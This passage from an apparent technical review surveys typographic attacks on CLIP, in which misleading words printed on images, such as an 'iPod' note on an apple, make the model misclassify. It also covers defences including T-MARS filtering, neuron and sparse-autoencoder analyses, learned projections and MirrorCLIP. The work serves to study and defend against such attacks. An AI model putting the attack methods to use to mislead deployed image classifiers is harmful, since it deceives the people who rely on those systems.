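Maini and colleagues designed T-MARS (Text Masking and Re-Scoring) to keep the useful part of CLIP filtering and remove its bias toward images containing text. They first sorted 500 LAION image–caption pairs by hand. In about 40% of them, text in the picture matched the caption, and in half of those, only the text matched. Deleting every picture with matching text would therefore delete many useful photographs too.

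T-MARS has three steps:

1. A detector finds the areas that contain text. It doesn't have to read the words, which makes it about ten times cheaper than methods that do.
2. The program covers each area with the average colour of the pixels around it.
3. CLIP scores the masked picture against the original caption, and the program discards the half of the pairs with the lowest scores.

The new model then trains on the original pictures, with their text intact. The masked copies serve only to choose the pairs.

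The table shows what happened to the 500 pairs. The last column is for an earlier method that discards a pair if the picture's text and the caption share five characters in a row.

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs | Kept by T-MARS | Kept by text matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7% | 29% | 100% |
| Visible content, no text in picture | 46.7% | 67% | 99% |
| Visible content, unrelated text in picture | 9.8% | 71% | 89% |
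| Visible content and text | 19.1% | 48% | 22% |
| Text only | 20.7% | 7% | 8% |

Both methods removed nearly all the pairs that matched only through text. T-MARS kept more than twice as many of the pairs that matched in both ways as the other method did, but it also discarded a third of the ordinary photographs because their similarity to their captions was low.

Maini and colleagues then trained models on the filtered data, using the same number of training examples for each method. With a pool of 64 million LAION pairs, a ResNet-50 reached 26.3% on ImageNet without further filtering, 25.7% with plain CLIP filtering and 32.5% with T-MARS. With a pool of 128 million pairs from DataComp, a benchmark for filtering methods, the corresponding figures were 17.6%, 27.3% and 33.0%, a gain of 5.7 points for T-MARS over plain CLIP filtering. The 6.5-point gain in the paper's abstract came from combining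 T-MARS with a second filter for mislabelled pairs.

The DataComp results also show a doubtful drop in retrieval, the task of finding the right picture for a caption or the reverse, from 32.8% with CLIP filtering to 29.4% with T-MARS. The table repeats the overall average in the retrieval column for CLIP filtering and three other baselines, and Lin and colleagues give a lower retrieval score than the table does for one of them, the unfiltered pool. On the 64 million LAION pairs, retrieval rose from 23.4% to 25.0%.

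Maini and colleagues tested accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, without adding misleading words to the pictures. Their results show that T-MARS improves object recognition, but not that it makes a model harder to fool with such words. The pictures T-MARS keeps still include many whose text matches the caption, so a model trained on them can still learn to read.

### Removing every picture with text

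Lin and colleagues tried the more drastic remedy of removing every LAION-2B picture in which the software found text. They also kept only pairs with high scores for similarity and visual appeal, and deleted near-duplicates, which left 107 million pairs. A CLIP model trained on them averaged 0.163 on the blank-background test, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP.

Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model and 66.6% for one trained on LAION-2B. Those models were trained on about 4 and 20 times as many pairs, so we can't tell from these figures how much removing text lowered accuracy. The new model beat the one trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs, which reached 45.9%, but it also benefited from the other filters. A fair test would compare it with a model trained on 107 million pairs selected in the same way, but with text pictures left in.

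The blank-background test contains no object to compete with the word, so it doesn't show which of the two a model would favor. OpenCLIP's LAION-2B model scored higher on it than OpenAI's CLIP, 0.368 to 0.317, though similarity scores from different models may not share a scale. In the sticky-note test, however, the LAION-2B version of ViT-B/32 chose the object more often than OpenAI's version did. Lin and colleagues clearly weakened reading by cleaning the training data, but they did not test the model on pictures where a word contradicts an object.

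The larger gap in the evidence concerns OpenAI's own dataset. LAION-2B can't substitute for it, because LAION-2B was selected partly with OpenAI's CLIP, which could already read. The retraining experiments show that parrot captions are enough to teach a model to read, so they are probably how OpenAI's CLIP learned too. The experiments don't explain why OpenAI's encoders follow written words so much more often than most later ones.

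### Newer encoders that read better

Some developers now try to make their models read better. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained Google's successor to SigLIP on WebLI, a collection of 10 billion pictures with captions in 109 languages. The encoder learned to match pictures with texts and also to produce patch vectors from which a small language network could write captions. Earlier work had found that training on captioning improves reading. Parrot captions help in a second way here, because the language network can reproduce them by copying words from the picture.

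Tschannen and colleagues connected the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 encoders to the same language model and fine-tuned the result for each task. With the 400-million-parameter encoders and 384-by-384-pixel images, switching to SigLIP 2 raised the TextVQA score from 69.7% to 74.0% and the VQAv2 score from 84.3% to 85.2%. Reading therefore improved without the decline on other questions seen with BLIP. But SigLIP 2 differs from SigLIP in several ways, and these scores don't show which change helped.

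The developers also filtered the data to reduce bias in social attributes such as gender, but this filter did not address lettering. For the smallest encoders, they added a final training stage in which a larger SigLIP 2 model helped choose the training pairs. The method favours pairs that the larger model matches well and the smaller one has yet to learn. If the larger model reads text in images better, some of these pairs could have parrot captions, which would be a new form of the loop that began with LAION. Tschannen and colleagues did not report testing this.

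Westerhoff and colleagues ran their sticky-note tests on 11 original SigLIP encoders trained on WebLI, but not on SigLIP 2. The SigLIP encoders chose the object on 81.0% to 89.7% of the handwritten notes, compared with 32.0% to 60.8% for OpenAI's nine encoders. SigLIP encoders can support a TextVQA score of nearly 70%, so their resistance can't come simply from an inability to read.

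## Neurons that respond to both a thing and its name

On the web, the caption "spider" may accompany a photograph of a spider or a picture of the printed word. CLIP's training pulls both pictures towards the same text embedding, so it favours similar representations of the two if the encoder can recognise written words. Goh and colleagues found single units in CLIP that respond to both a thing and its written name, and linked them to typographic attacks. There is good evidence that such units exist, but it is harder to show that they cause the errors seen in these attacks.

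### The Spider-Man neuron

Goh and colleagues mainly studied RN50x4, a CLIP model whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50. They focused on its last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons. Each neuron's activation measures how strongly a picture contains whatever the neuron detects.

The researchers used three methods to find out what each neuron responds to. First, they ran a large collection of pictures through the model and picked out those that activated each neuron most, which is how Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov came across the Spider-Man neuron. They also used feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise one neuron's activation. For a neuron that responds to South Africa, the program drew the word "Imbewu", which the researchers then learned was the name of a South African television drama. Finally, they turned English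 words into pictures and recorded which words activated each neuron most.

The Spider-Man neuron is number 244 in its layer. The table compares it with a cell in the human brain and with a neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier.

| Kind of picture | Human "Halle Berry" cell | CLIP's Spider-Man neuron | Inception v1's person neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Halle Berry, even in costume | Spiders and Spider-Man in costume | Human faces |
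| Drawings | Sketches of Halle Berry | Comics and spider-themed icons | No significant response |
| Writing | Her name | "Spider" and some other words | No significant response |

Goh and colleagues inspected a sample of 50 neurons to see how many had a clear subject. They could interpret 76%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated but recognisable things, and they could make no sense of the remaining 6%. Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. These percentages don't measure how many neurons respond to both a thing and its name.

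The pictures that excite a neuron most can give a misleading idea of its usual behaviour. For a neuron that responds to East Africa, the team labelled more than 400 pictures without seeing how strongly each one activated it. Flags and country names produced the strongest activations. Medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of people in the pictures.

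### The comparison with human cells

The "Halle Berry" cell comes from a 2005 study by Quiroga and colleagues, who recorded from electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy. The cells they found are in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. Their resemblance to neurons in CLIP shows that a network trained to match pictures with captions can develop a response pattern also found in the brain, but not that the two develop it in the same way or use it for the same purpose. Quiroga linked the cells to memory, but Goh and colleagues moved that part of his remarks to a note because it was less relevant to CLIP.

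CLIP's neurons also respond to many related things. A neuron for Barack Obama responds weakly to Michelle Obama, and one for morning responds to pictures of breakfast. Many things that CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. OpenAI's researchers reported that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that CLIP stored the information as a pattern across many neurons.

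The human comparison also gives a reason to doubt that shared neurons alone explain the attacks. People have cells that respond to both a person and her name, yet they don't mistake an apple with a note reading "iPod" for an iPod. If CLIP's neurons work similarly, something else must give the writing too much weight in the final answer.

### From a written word to a class score

The proposed explanation is that a written word activates a neuron that also responds to some object, and the neuron raises the score of that object's class above the correct one's. The standard example is the finance neuron, number 1330, which responds to piggy banks and to "$$$", "price" and "cheap". Writing dollar signs on a picture of a dog can make the model classify it as a piggy bank.

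A linear classifier makes the second step easy to see. If x_k is the activation of neuron k, the score of class c is

z_c = b_c + Σ_k w_ck·x_k

where the weights w_ck and the constant b_c come from training. Goh and colleagues trained a sparse version, in which most weights are zero and each ImageNet class uses only about three neurons on average. The correct class was among its five highest-scoring ones for 56.4% of the pictures. This is poor by modern standards, but with three neurons per class it shows that single neurons carry a lot of information about what a picture contains.

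Typed labels work in a similar way. As an approximation, a label's embedding assigns a weight to each image neuron, so the label "piggy bank" can give the finance neuron a large weight without further training. The team tested this approximation for words such as "jealous" and "bored". For each word, they raised the activation of the neuron with the largest weight while the model processed a blank picture, and the word's score rose. Because they changed only one neuron, this is direct evidence that a neuron can raise a label's score. But they tested emotions on a blank picture, where no visible object competed with the word.

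Goh and colleagues found attack words by inspecting neurons, which supports the idea that these neurons connect written words to the model's answers. One such word, "meow", often made the model answer "Siamese cat". The word is not part of that name, so its effect probably depends on an association between the sound and the animal.

### Whether the neurons respond to meaning or spelling

To study how CLIP represents written words, Goh and colleagues made what they call image-based word embeddings. They rendered a word as a picture, passed it through the image encoder and subtracted the average result for 10,000 English words. If V(w) is the vector of activations for a picture of the word w, its embedding is

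e(w) = V(w) − mean of V over all the words

The subtraction removes what all the pictures have in common. Before it, the pictures of the words "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mainly because both showed black letters on a white background. After it, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" still had a similarity of 0.52, the highest for any word that didn't contain "terror". The embeddings therefore include prejudiced associations from the web as well as the meanings of words.

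The table shows some of the nearest neighbours of three words, next to those from an earlier model trained only on text.

| Word | Neighbours in the text model | Neighbours in CLIP's image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| France | Austria, Belgium, Germany | French, Francis, Paris, Pairs |
| Jesus | God, Sati, Christ | Christ, God, Bible |
| Xbox | Amiga, Playstation, Msx | Gaming, Nintendo, Box, Lightbox |

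"Nintendo" is close to "Xbox" in meaning, while "Lightbox" only looks similar. "Pairs" is probably near "France" because it resembles "Paris". The encoder therefore represents both meaning and spelling. Some neurons respond only to letter patterns, such as words ending in "-ing". When the team left out these neurons, adding and subtracting word vectors sometimes gave sensible results, such as "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" giving "Queen".

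The best evidence that CLIP represents the meaning of words is a neuron that responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", which look quite different. CLIP also recognises scripts such as Arabic and Chinese, which excite the neurons for the corresponding regions. But the team found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

### Problems with the explanation

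Goh and colleagues found some of the attack words, such as "pizza" and "iPod", by trying class names rather than by examining neurons. These words show that CLIP can read text in images, but they would work equally well if the information passed through neurons that respond only to writing.

They also attacked a different classifier from the sparse one. It was far more accurate on clean pictures, so it must have used more information than three neurons per class provide. We therefore can't use the sparse weights to determine how much of an attack's effect passed through any one neuron.

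OpenAI described the attack on the dog as forcing the finance neuron to fire. But writing on a picture changes many neurons at once. If Δx_k is the change in neuron k, the score of a class changes by

Δz_c = Σ_k w_ck·Δx_k

A neuron's strong response to the dollar signs doesn't prove that it caused the wrong answer. Suppose the dollar signs raise the "piggy bank" score by 6 through the finance neuron and by 5 through all the others, and that "dog" had been ahead by 4. If we switched off the finance neuron, the score would still rise by 5 and the answer would still be wrong. To show that the neuron was responsible, we would have to switch it off while the model processes attacked pictures and measure how often the right answer returns.

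Even that test could miss a neuron's role. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt found in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) that removing a single neuron from a CLIP vision transformer reveals little because other neurons compensate. They instead traced how each neuron contributes to the output through the later attention heads, and found that its contribution was significant for only about 2% of images. A neuron could therefore matter greatly for one written word and hardly at all for others.

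The presence of shared neurons doesn't predict how strong the typographic effect is. Goh and colleagues found these neurons in CLIP models of all sizes, but OpenAI's encoders differed widely in the sticky-note test by Westerhoff and colleagues.

### Neurons for colours and colour words

Colour words let researchers compare neurons that respond only to a word with neurons that also respond to what it names. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, made this comparison in all layers of a CLIP model with a ResNet encoder. They used 495,000 pictures, each showing the name of one colour written in a second colour on a background of a third. CLIP usually named the written colour in these pictures instead of the ink colour.

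For each neuron, the researchers took the pictures that activated it most and calculated what share of the total activation came from pictures with a given property, such as the written word "red". A colour-word neuron has a high share for one colour word, whatever colour it is written in. A multimodal colour neuron has high shares for a colour's name, for text in that colour and for backgrounds of that colour.

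Arias and colleagues found many neurons that respond selectively to text, especially in the deepest layers, where colour-word neurons became more common. Multimodal colour neurons were fewer and appeared in shallower layers. The earlier work, however, had found a neuron in the last layer that responds to yellow things and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The two studies used different criteria, so both results may be right.

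CLIP's many word neurons could also cause the error. A neuron that responds only to the written word "red" can raise the score of the label "red", because captions in the training data often repeated words visible in their pictures. That label could then score highest even if no neuron that also detects red ink responds. Arias and colleagues didn't switch neurons on or off, so they can't tell which route matters more. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch, so Arias and colleagues are probably wrong to suggest that learning to read replaced some of the colour neurons CLIP had acquired in an earlier round of training on ImageNet.

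### Sparse autoencoders and text features

Looking at neurons one at a time has a basic limitation, since a neuron may respond to several things and a concept may involve many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vector x from a few items in a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ_i a_i·v_i

Each v_i is a direction, usually called a feature, and a_i measures how strongly it is present. Most of the a_i are zero for any one picture, and b is the same for all pictures.

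*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoder features with neurons in the last layer of a ViT-B/32. The researchers set single features or neurons to high values and counted how many of 5,000 words became much more probable as labels. A quarter of the neurons together made about 50 words much more probable, and a quarter of the features about 550. The features reached more words because there were 49,152 of them, 64 times the number of neurons. On average, each feature accounted for fewer words than a neuron did.

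Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, used features to find the causes of wrong answers. They estimated how much a picture's similarity to a label would fall if they set one feature to zero. They then looked for features that contributed far more to a label's score when the picture showed something else than they normally did when it showed the labelled thing. This turned up over 220 failures, some caused by lettering in the picture. Larger models did better but still had the problem. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, deleting the features with the highest estimates lowered the scores fastest. This supports the estimates, but it doesn't show that deleting a text feature would correct a typographic error.

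Joseph and colleagues added misleading words to ImageNet photographs and selected the features whose average activation rose by more than a set amount. They then included features that pointed in similar directions, for a total of 495, about 1% of the dictionary. Setting these features to zero raised accuracy on three sets of pictures with misleading words.

| Test pictures | Accuracy before | Accuracy with text features removed |
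|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66% | 72% |
| PAINT | 63% | 67% |
| Sticky-note photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues | 54% | 79% |

The PAINT set has only 110 pictures, so its four-point gain means that only about four more pictures were classified correctly. The 25-point gain on the last set is much harder to attribute to chance. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.7 points, so these features contributed little to the model's object recognition.

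These results show that text features help cause the errors, but they are weaker evidence about neurons that respond to both a word and the object it names. The selection favoured features that respond to lettering in general. A feature that responds only to the word "spider" would be active on few of the altered pictures, so its average would barely rise. Features like the Spider-Man neuron may therefore have been left in place and could account for some of the remaining errors.

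A change inside the model can also correct the answer without removing any text feature. The 2025 paper *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* describes an experiment with neurons that produce unusually large vectors at a few patches of a picture. The researchers located the lettering with OCR and used these neurons to move the large vectors onto the patches that contained it. This hid the word from the rest of the model, and the attack success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.6%, about the same as when the researchers erased the lettering from the picture. They changed only about 0.02% of the neurons and had chosen none of them for a response to text. So restoring the right answer by altering neurons doesn't show that those neurons stored the word.

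In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries that keep each attention head's output separate, and found two kinds of feature in the late layers. Object features respond to similar pictures, such as photographs of mallards. Text features respond to product labels, book covers and watermarks in pictures that otherwise have little in common. One text feature groups pictures with the similar-looking names "Tamron" and "Tabor".

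To find the heads with the most text features, researchers measured how strongly each head's features depended on the patches with lettering. Replacing real words with scrambled characters gave almost the same ranking of heads in a ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.978) and a similar one in the larger ViT-H/14 (0.794), so these heads respond to the look of writing even when it doesn't form real words. Many individual features are more specific. The researchers also printed 100 different words on pictures and looked at the ten that activated each feature most strongly. For 69% of the text features in one late layer of the ViT-B/16, at least half of those ten pictures had the same word on them.

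Liu, Ye and colleagues also restored many correct answers, but by changing whole attention heads rather than single features. Because their test with 100 words varied only the lettering, it can't show whether a feature for the word "goose" also responds to a picture of a goose.

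## Separating written words from visible objects in CLIP's embedding space

CLIP's answer depends on a single embedding of the whole image. If a photo of an apple with a note reading "iPod" scores higher with "iPod" than with "apple", there are two possible reasons. CLIP may represent the written word and the device so similarly that the embedding doesn't distinguish them, or the embedding may contain both the apple and the word, and the similarity score mixes them. We can remove the word and recover the apple only in the second case.

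Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found some evidence for both in ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512 dimensions.

### Pictures of words as labels

"Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP" first tests whether the image encoder connects a written word with the thing it names. The test leaves out the text encoder and instead uses image embeddings of each class name, rendered on a white background, as labels. CLIP classifies a photograph of a playground correctly if the photograph's embedding is more similar to that of the rendered word "playground" than to that of any other rendered word.

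It did so for 15.58% of photographs in Places365, a collection of 365 kinds of scene, and 10.58% of those in ImageNet. Guessing would give about 0.27% and 0.1% (the paper's table swaps these two figures). With ordinary typed labels, CLIP reached 37.25% and 56.72%. So the image encoder connects written words with their meanings, but much less reliably than the text encoder does.

The connection could be weak and still produce this result. Pictures of words tend to have very similar embeddings, as Goh and colleagues found. Let m be what the embeddings of all these pictures have in common and d_k what is particular to word k. The match with a photograph's embedding f is then

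f·(m + d_k) = f·m + f·d_k

The term f·m is the same for every word, so f·d_k determines the ranking, however small it is. "Playground" can therefore rank first even if the embeddings of its picture and the photograph point in quite different directions. Some photographs may also have matched because the class name was written in them, for example on a shop's sign.

### Reading strings that mean nothing

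Materzyńska and colleagues then tested whether CLIP can read strings of letters that aren't words. They rendered 20,000 English words and 20,000 strings of three to eight random letters as images. For each image, CLIP had to find the matching typed string among 20,000.

CLIP correctly matched images of written strings to their typed versions for 76.38% of real words and 61.77% of nonsense strings, compared with a chance rate of 1 in 20,000. CLIP had probably never seen most of the nonsense strings, so its image and text encoders must both represent letters in some way that doesn't depend on meaning. Accuracy was about 15 points higher for real words, which suggests that familiarity helps.

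Later work shows that larger encoders also represent the written word. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) printed wrong class names on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and trained linear classifiers to name either the object or the printed word from the class token. At the last layer, the word classifier was more than 99% accurate in every model tested, up to the very large ViT-bigG. It only had to choose among 100 familiar names, which is much easier than finding a random string among 20,000.

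### Removing a direction from a vector

If the embedding contains the word as separate information, a projection might remove it. A projection deletes the part of a vector that points in a chosen direction and leaves the rest alone. For a direction u of length 1, the vector x becomes

x′ = x − (u·x)u

An invented two-dimensional example shows how separating written words from visible objects can correct an answer. The first number in each vector measures how much something looks like an apple rather than an iPod, and the second measures how strongly it is associated with the written word "iPod". The label "apple" is (1, 0), and the label "iPod" is (−0.6, 0.8) because it matches both the device and the written word.

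The picture of the apple with the note has the embedding (0.28, 0.96). Its similarity is 0.28 with "apple" and 0.60 with "iPod", so CLIP labels it "iPod". The direction of the writing is u = (0, 1). Removing the component along u from all three vectors leaves (0.28, 0) for the picture, (1, 0) for "apple" and (−0.6, 0) for "iPod". The picture's vector now points the same way as "apple" and the opposite way from "iPod".

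To remove several directions at once, we can put them side by side as the columns of a matrix U and multiply each vector by

P = I − U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. *SANER* (2024), a paper on social bias in CLIP, describes an earlier method that uses this formula to remove gender from text embeddings. The columns of U are the embeddings of phrases such as "A photo of a woman", so the method needs no training. Lettering is harder to remove this way because no short list of phrases covers everything that someone might write on a note.

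### Training the two projections

Materzyńska and colleagues instead learned which directions to keep, training one matrix to preserve written words ("learn to spell") and another to preserve the visible scene ("forget to spell"). Each matrix W turns an embedding of 512 numbers into a shorter one, and CLIP then compares Wf with Wg instead of f with g.

Every training example had five parts:

1. a photograph from ImageNet
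2. its typed label, such as "an image of a mallard"
3. a picture of a random string on a white background
4. the same string, typed
5. the photograph with the string printed on it

Half of the strings were English words and the other half random letters. CLIP's own encoders stayed frozen, and only W changed during training.

The method uses six losses, each of which compares two of the five parts with the same kind of formula that trained CLIP.

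| Pairs that match through the visible scene | Pairs that match through the writing |
|---|---|
| Photograph and its label | Picture of the string and typed string |
| Photograph with added string and the label | Photograph with added string and picture of the string |
| Photograph with added string and clean photograph | Photograph with added string and typed string |

If V is the sum of the three visual losses and T the sum of the three writing losses, the two matrices minimise

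L_spell = T − V + γR(W)

L_forget = V − T + γR(W)

Training maximises the losses with minus signs, which pushes apart the pairs that the matrix should no longer match. R(W) is a penalty with a weight γ of 0.5. Using all six losses did not give the best results. The final "learn to spell" matrix minimises the three writing losses and maximises one visual loss, while "forget to spell" minimises the three visual losses and maximises one writing loss.

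### Why the matrix has to stay orthogonal

The penalty is

R(W) = ‖I − WWᵀ‖

It is zero when the rows of W have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The new similarity score then depends on

(Wf)·(Wg) = f·(WᵀW g)

and WᵀW is a projection, like P above. If W has 512 rows, WᵀW is the identity and the scores stay the same, because W only rotates the space. Materzyńska and colleagues got almost the same accuracy as plain CLIP when they tried this. A matrix that satisfies the penalty can therefore change CLIP's answers only by leaving directions out.

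Removing the penalty lowered the "forget to spell" matrix's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 50.37% to 12.89%. The matrix also became much worse at matching photographs with copies that had real words printed on them, falling from 97.84% to 23.48%. When it was used to guide an image generator, every prompt produced the same red pattern. The "learn to spell" matrix declined less, from 91.89% to 82.07% on pictures of real words.

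Materzyńska and colleagues attribute the collapse to the matrix no longer preserving what CLIP had learned. Without the penalty, the matrix can stretch one direction tenfold and shrink another to almost nothing. The losses with minus signs probably encourage this, because stretching a few directions is an easy way to pull pairs apart. The directions that distinguish a mallard from a goose may then carry very little weight. The penalty prevents this by preserving the original CLIP weight of every direction that W keeps.

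### What each projection keeps

The number of rows in W determines how many dimensions remain. "Learn to spell" worked best with 64 dimensions and "forget to spell" with 256. The table gives their accuracy in percent on examples held out from training.

| Task | Plain CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a clean photograph | 56.72 | 0.19 | 50.37 |
| Name the object in a photograph with an added string | 33.04 | 0.13 | 40.62 |
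| Match a picture of a real word with the typed word | 76.27 | 91.89 | 1.39 |
| Match a picture of a nonsense string with the typed string | 61.88 | 88.15 | 0.09 |
| Match a photograph with an added real word to the clean photograph | 89.97 | 1.21 | 97.84 |

The "learn to spell" projection recognised written words much better than plain CLIP but could hardly recognise objects. So the rest of the embedding had interfered with recognising words, just as writing interferes with recognising objects.

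The "learn to spell" projection also worked on real lettering. Materzyńska and colleagues tested it on IIIT5K, a collection of words cropped from photographs, where CLIP had to choose among 1,000 words. Plain CLIP got 69.43% right, compared with 67.67% for the 128-dimensional projection and 64.56% for the 64-dimensional one. Without the penalty, the 64-dimensional projection got only 44.80% right.

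With the "forget to spell" projection, CLIP could read almost no text, but its object recognition accuracy on clean photographs fell by 6.4 points. Adding a string to the photographs lowered accuracy by 23.7 points for plain CLIP and by 9.8 points with the projection. Because the projection started from a lower accuracy, it gained only 7.6 points over plain CLIP on photographs with added strings.

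### Photographs with misleading labels

The gain was much larger on real photographs. Materzyńska and colleagues took 180 photographs of 20 objects with eight misleading labels. Plain CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of them, and CLIP with the "forget to spell" projection did so in 77.2%. Although trained only on printed strings, the projection also worked on a different kind of lettering.

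This is good evidence that CLIP's embedding contains information about both the object and the word. The projection applies the same fixed matrix to every picture's embedding and has no other input. If the word had replaced the object in the embedding, no matrix could have recovered the object.

But the gain was much smaller on other photographs. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, tested the released projection on two more sets of real photographs and on ten standard image collections, with and without printed words. The table shows accuracy in percent.

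| Test pictures | Plain CLIP | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues | 43.3 | 77.8 |
| PAINT photographs | 50.0 | 55.5 |
| RTA-100 photographs | 47.2 | 57.6 |
| Ten collections with printed words, average | 34.6 | 37.4 |
| The same ten collections without added words, average | 61.6 | 49.5 |

Azuma and Matsui counted 171 pictures in the original set instead of 180, which may partly explain why plain CLIP scored lower in their test than in the original one. The projection gained 34.5 points on these photographs, but only 10.4 on RTA-100 and 5.5 on PAINT, where the gain amounts to six pictures. The original set repeats a few objects and words, so a projection that handles those well gets a high score. The 77.2% is therefore a poor guide to how well the method works in general.

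The projection also reduced accuracy on clean pictures by more than it had in the original ImageNet test. *CLIP in Mirror* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for each of the ten collections, with accuracy falling from 84.1% to 55.0% on photographs of food and from 58.7% to 40.3% on cars. Even with misleading words on the pictures, the projection did worse than plain CLIP on food (43.4% against 57.2%), cars and aircraft, though it did better on the other seven collections.

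These losses could affect other uses of the projection. *ASAP* (2024), a system for finding patterns that distinguish AI-generated pictures from real ones, applies "forget to spell" to CLIP's embeddings so that text doesn't obscure the important pixels. If the projection also removes the details that distinguish one dish from another, it may remove some of the patterns that *ASAP* is meant to find.

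### Whether the two kinds of information overlap

Materzyńska and colleagues concluded that their methods cleanly separate spelling from the processing of natural images. This fits the reading results, but the loss of object recognition suggests that the two overlap. The toy example can show how overlap could cause this loss. In that example, writing and appearance were at right angles, so removing the writing left a plain apple at (1, 0) unchanged. If the writing pointed along (0.6, 0.8) instead, removing it would turn the plain apple into (0.64, −0.48), which has a length of 0.8, a fifth shorter than before.

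The loss may have another cause. "Forget to spell" discards half of CLIP's dimensions, and it learned which to keep from ImageNet photographs alone. It may have discarded directions that matter for food or cars and have nothing to do with writing. The results fit this explanation, since accuracy in Azuma and Matsui's test fell by about 8 points on ImageNet and by 29 points on food. Researchers could test the two explanations by training a projection of the same size without any lettering and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Materzyńska and colleagues did not report such a test.

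One comparison keeps the matrix size fixed at 256 dimensions. When trained only on the three visual losses, the matrix matched 8.47% of pictures of real words with the typed word and correctly named 51.52% of clean ImageNet photographs. Adding the writing loss reduced word matching to 1.39% and object recognition to 50.37%. The drop of about one point in object recognition suggests a small overlap between how the embedding space represents written words and visible objects.

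The 64 dimensions of "learn to spell" don't settle the question either, because they are enough for reading but the other 448 may also contain information about the letters. If all of it were in those 64 dimensions, we could delete them and keep the other 448, with no need to go down to 256. The term "orthogonal" can also be misleading, because it means only that the rows within each matrix are at right angles. Materzyńska and colleagues trained the two matrices separately, and nothing in the losses makes the directions of one perpendicular to those of the other.

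If the visual part v and the reading part r of the embeddings were perpendicular, the score for a picture f and a label g would split neatly into

f·g = f_v·g_v + f_r·g_r

We can't tell from the sum alone whether "iPod" scored highly because the picture contains a device or a note. CLIP can therefore represent objects and written words separately and still give the wrong answer. The results from the nonsense strings, the linear classifiers and the recovered objects are all consistent with this. The pictures of class names show that the separation is incomplete, because some of a word's meaning also enters the image embedding.

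### Comparing a picture with its mirror image

Wang, Yang and colleagues found a way to separate written words from visible objects in CLIP's embeddings without training. Mirroring a picture of a dog leaves the dog recognizable, but it makes most words unreadable. Across ten image collections, the embeddings of a picture and its mirror image had an average cosine similarity of 0.985. The similarity fell to 0.823 when the picture had a misleading word printed on it.

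Their method, MirrorCLIP, goes through the 512 positions of the embedding and marks a position as textual if its number changes sign when the picture is mirrored. The other positions count as visual. On clean pictures, 6.8% of the positions were textual, compared with 24.3% after adding a word. If X is the embedding of the picture, X_f that of its mirror image and M_v a mask with 1 at the visual positions and 0 elsewhere, the vector for recognising objects is

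X_v = X_f + X⊙M_v

where ⊙ multiplies the numbers position by position. A similar formula uses the difference X − X_f to produce a vector for reading.

The researchers also tested parts of the method separately. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Vector compared with the labels | Objects, no added words | Objects, misleading words | Reading the misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 61.6 | 37.6 | 36.4 |
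| Visual positions of the original only | 61.7 | 46.0 | 23.2 |
| Embedding of the mirror image | 61.4 | 56.0 | 0.6 |
| Full method, for objects | 62.0 | 54.4 | 5.3 |
| Full method, for reading | 3.5 | 0.8 | 72.5 |

The full method raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words by about 17 points without lowering it on clean ones, but mirroring the picture alone did slightly better. Most of the benefit may therefore come from making the word unreadable before CLIP processes it, so the result is weak evidence about how the embedding is organised. Wang, Yang and colleagues kept part of the original embedding because mirroring alone would fail on a picture whose text was already reversed.

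Keeping only the visual positions is a better test of whether the embedding can be divided, since this vector contains no numbers from the mirror image. It gave half of the gain, and CLIP could still read 23.2% of the words. Single positions are probably a poor way to divide the embedding. CLIP's training loss depends only on the angles between embeddings, and rotating the whole space doesn't change those angles, so nothing in the loss makes writing line up with particular positions. A learned projection can use directions that combine several positions. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fully separate the two kinds of information, and it works poorly on words such as "mom" that look almost the same in a mirror.

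On the photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues, MirrorCLIP apparently got 133 of 180 right, or 73.89%. The results table lists this figure under PAINT, but no whole number of correct answers out of PAINT's 110 pictures gives that percentage, so the entries for PAINT and the photographs seem to be swapped. If so, MirrorCLIP scored a little lower than the projection on the photographs and clearly higher on PAINT (67.3%) and RTA-100 (64.9%).

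### Larger encoders

Azuma and Matsui tested the projection only on ViT-B/32, the model it was made for. Hufe et al. and Liu, Ye et al. worked with much larger encoders and cite the projection, but neither group included it in their comparisons. We therefore don't know how well a single matrix would work on those encoders.

Both groups limited what some attention heads contribute to the class token, so they changed the encoder's internal processing instead of editing its final embedding. On the photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues, the best version by Liu, Ye and colleagues raised average accuracy across five encoders from 45.6% to 82.4%. Its accuracy on clean pictures from 100 ImageNet classes fell from 81.5% to 80.5%.

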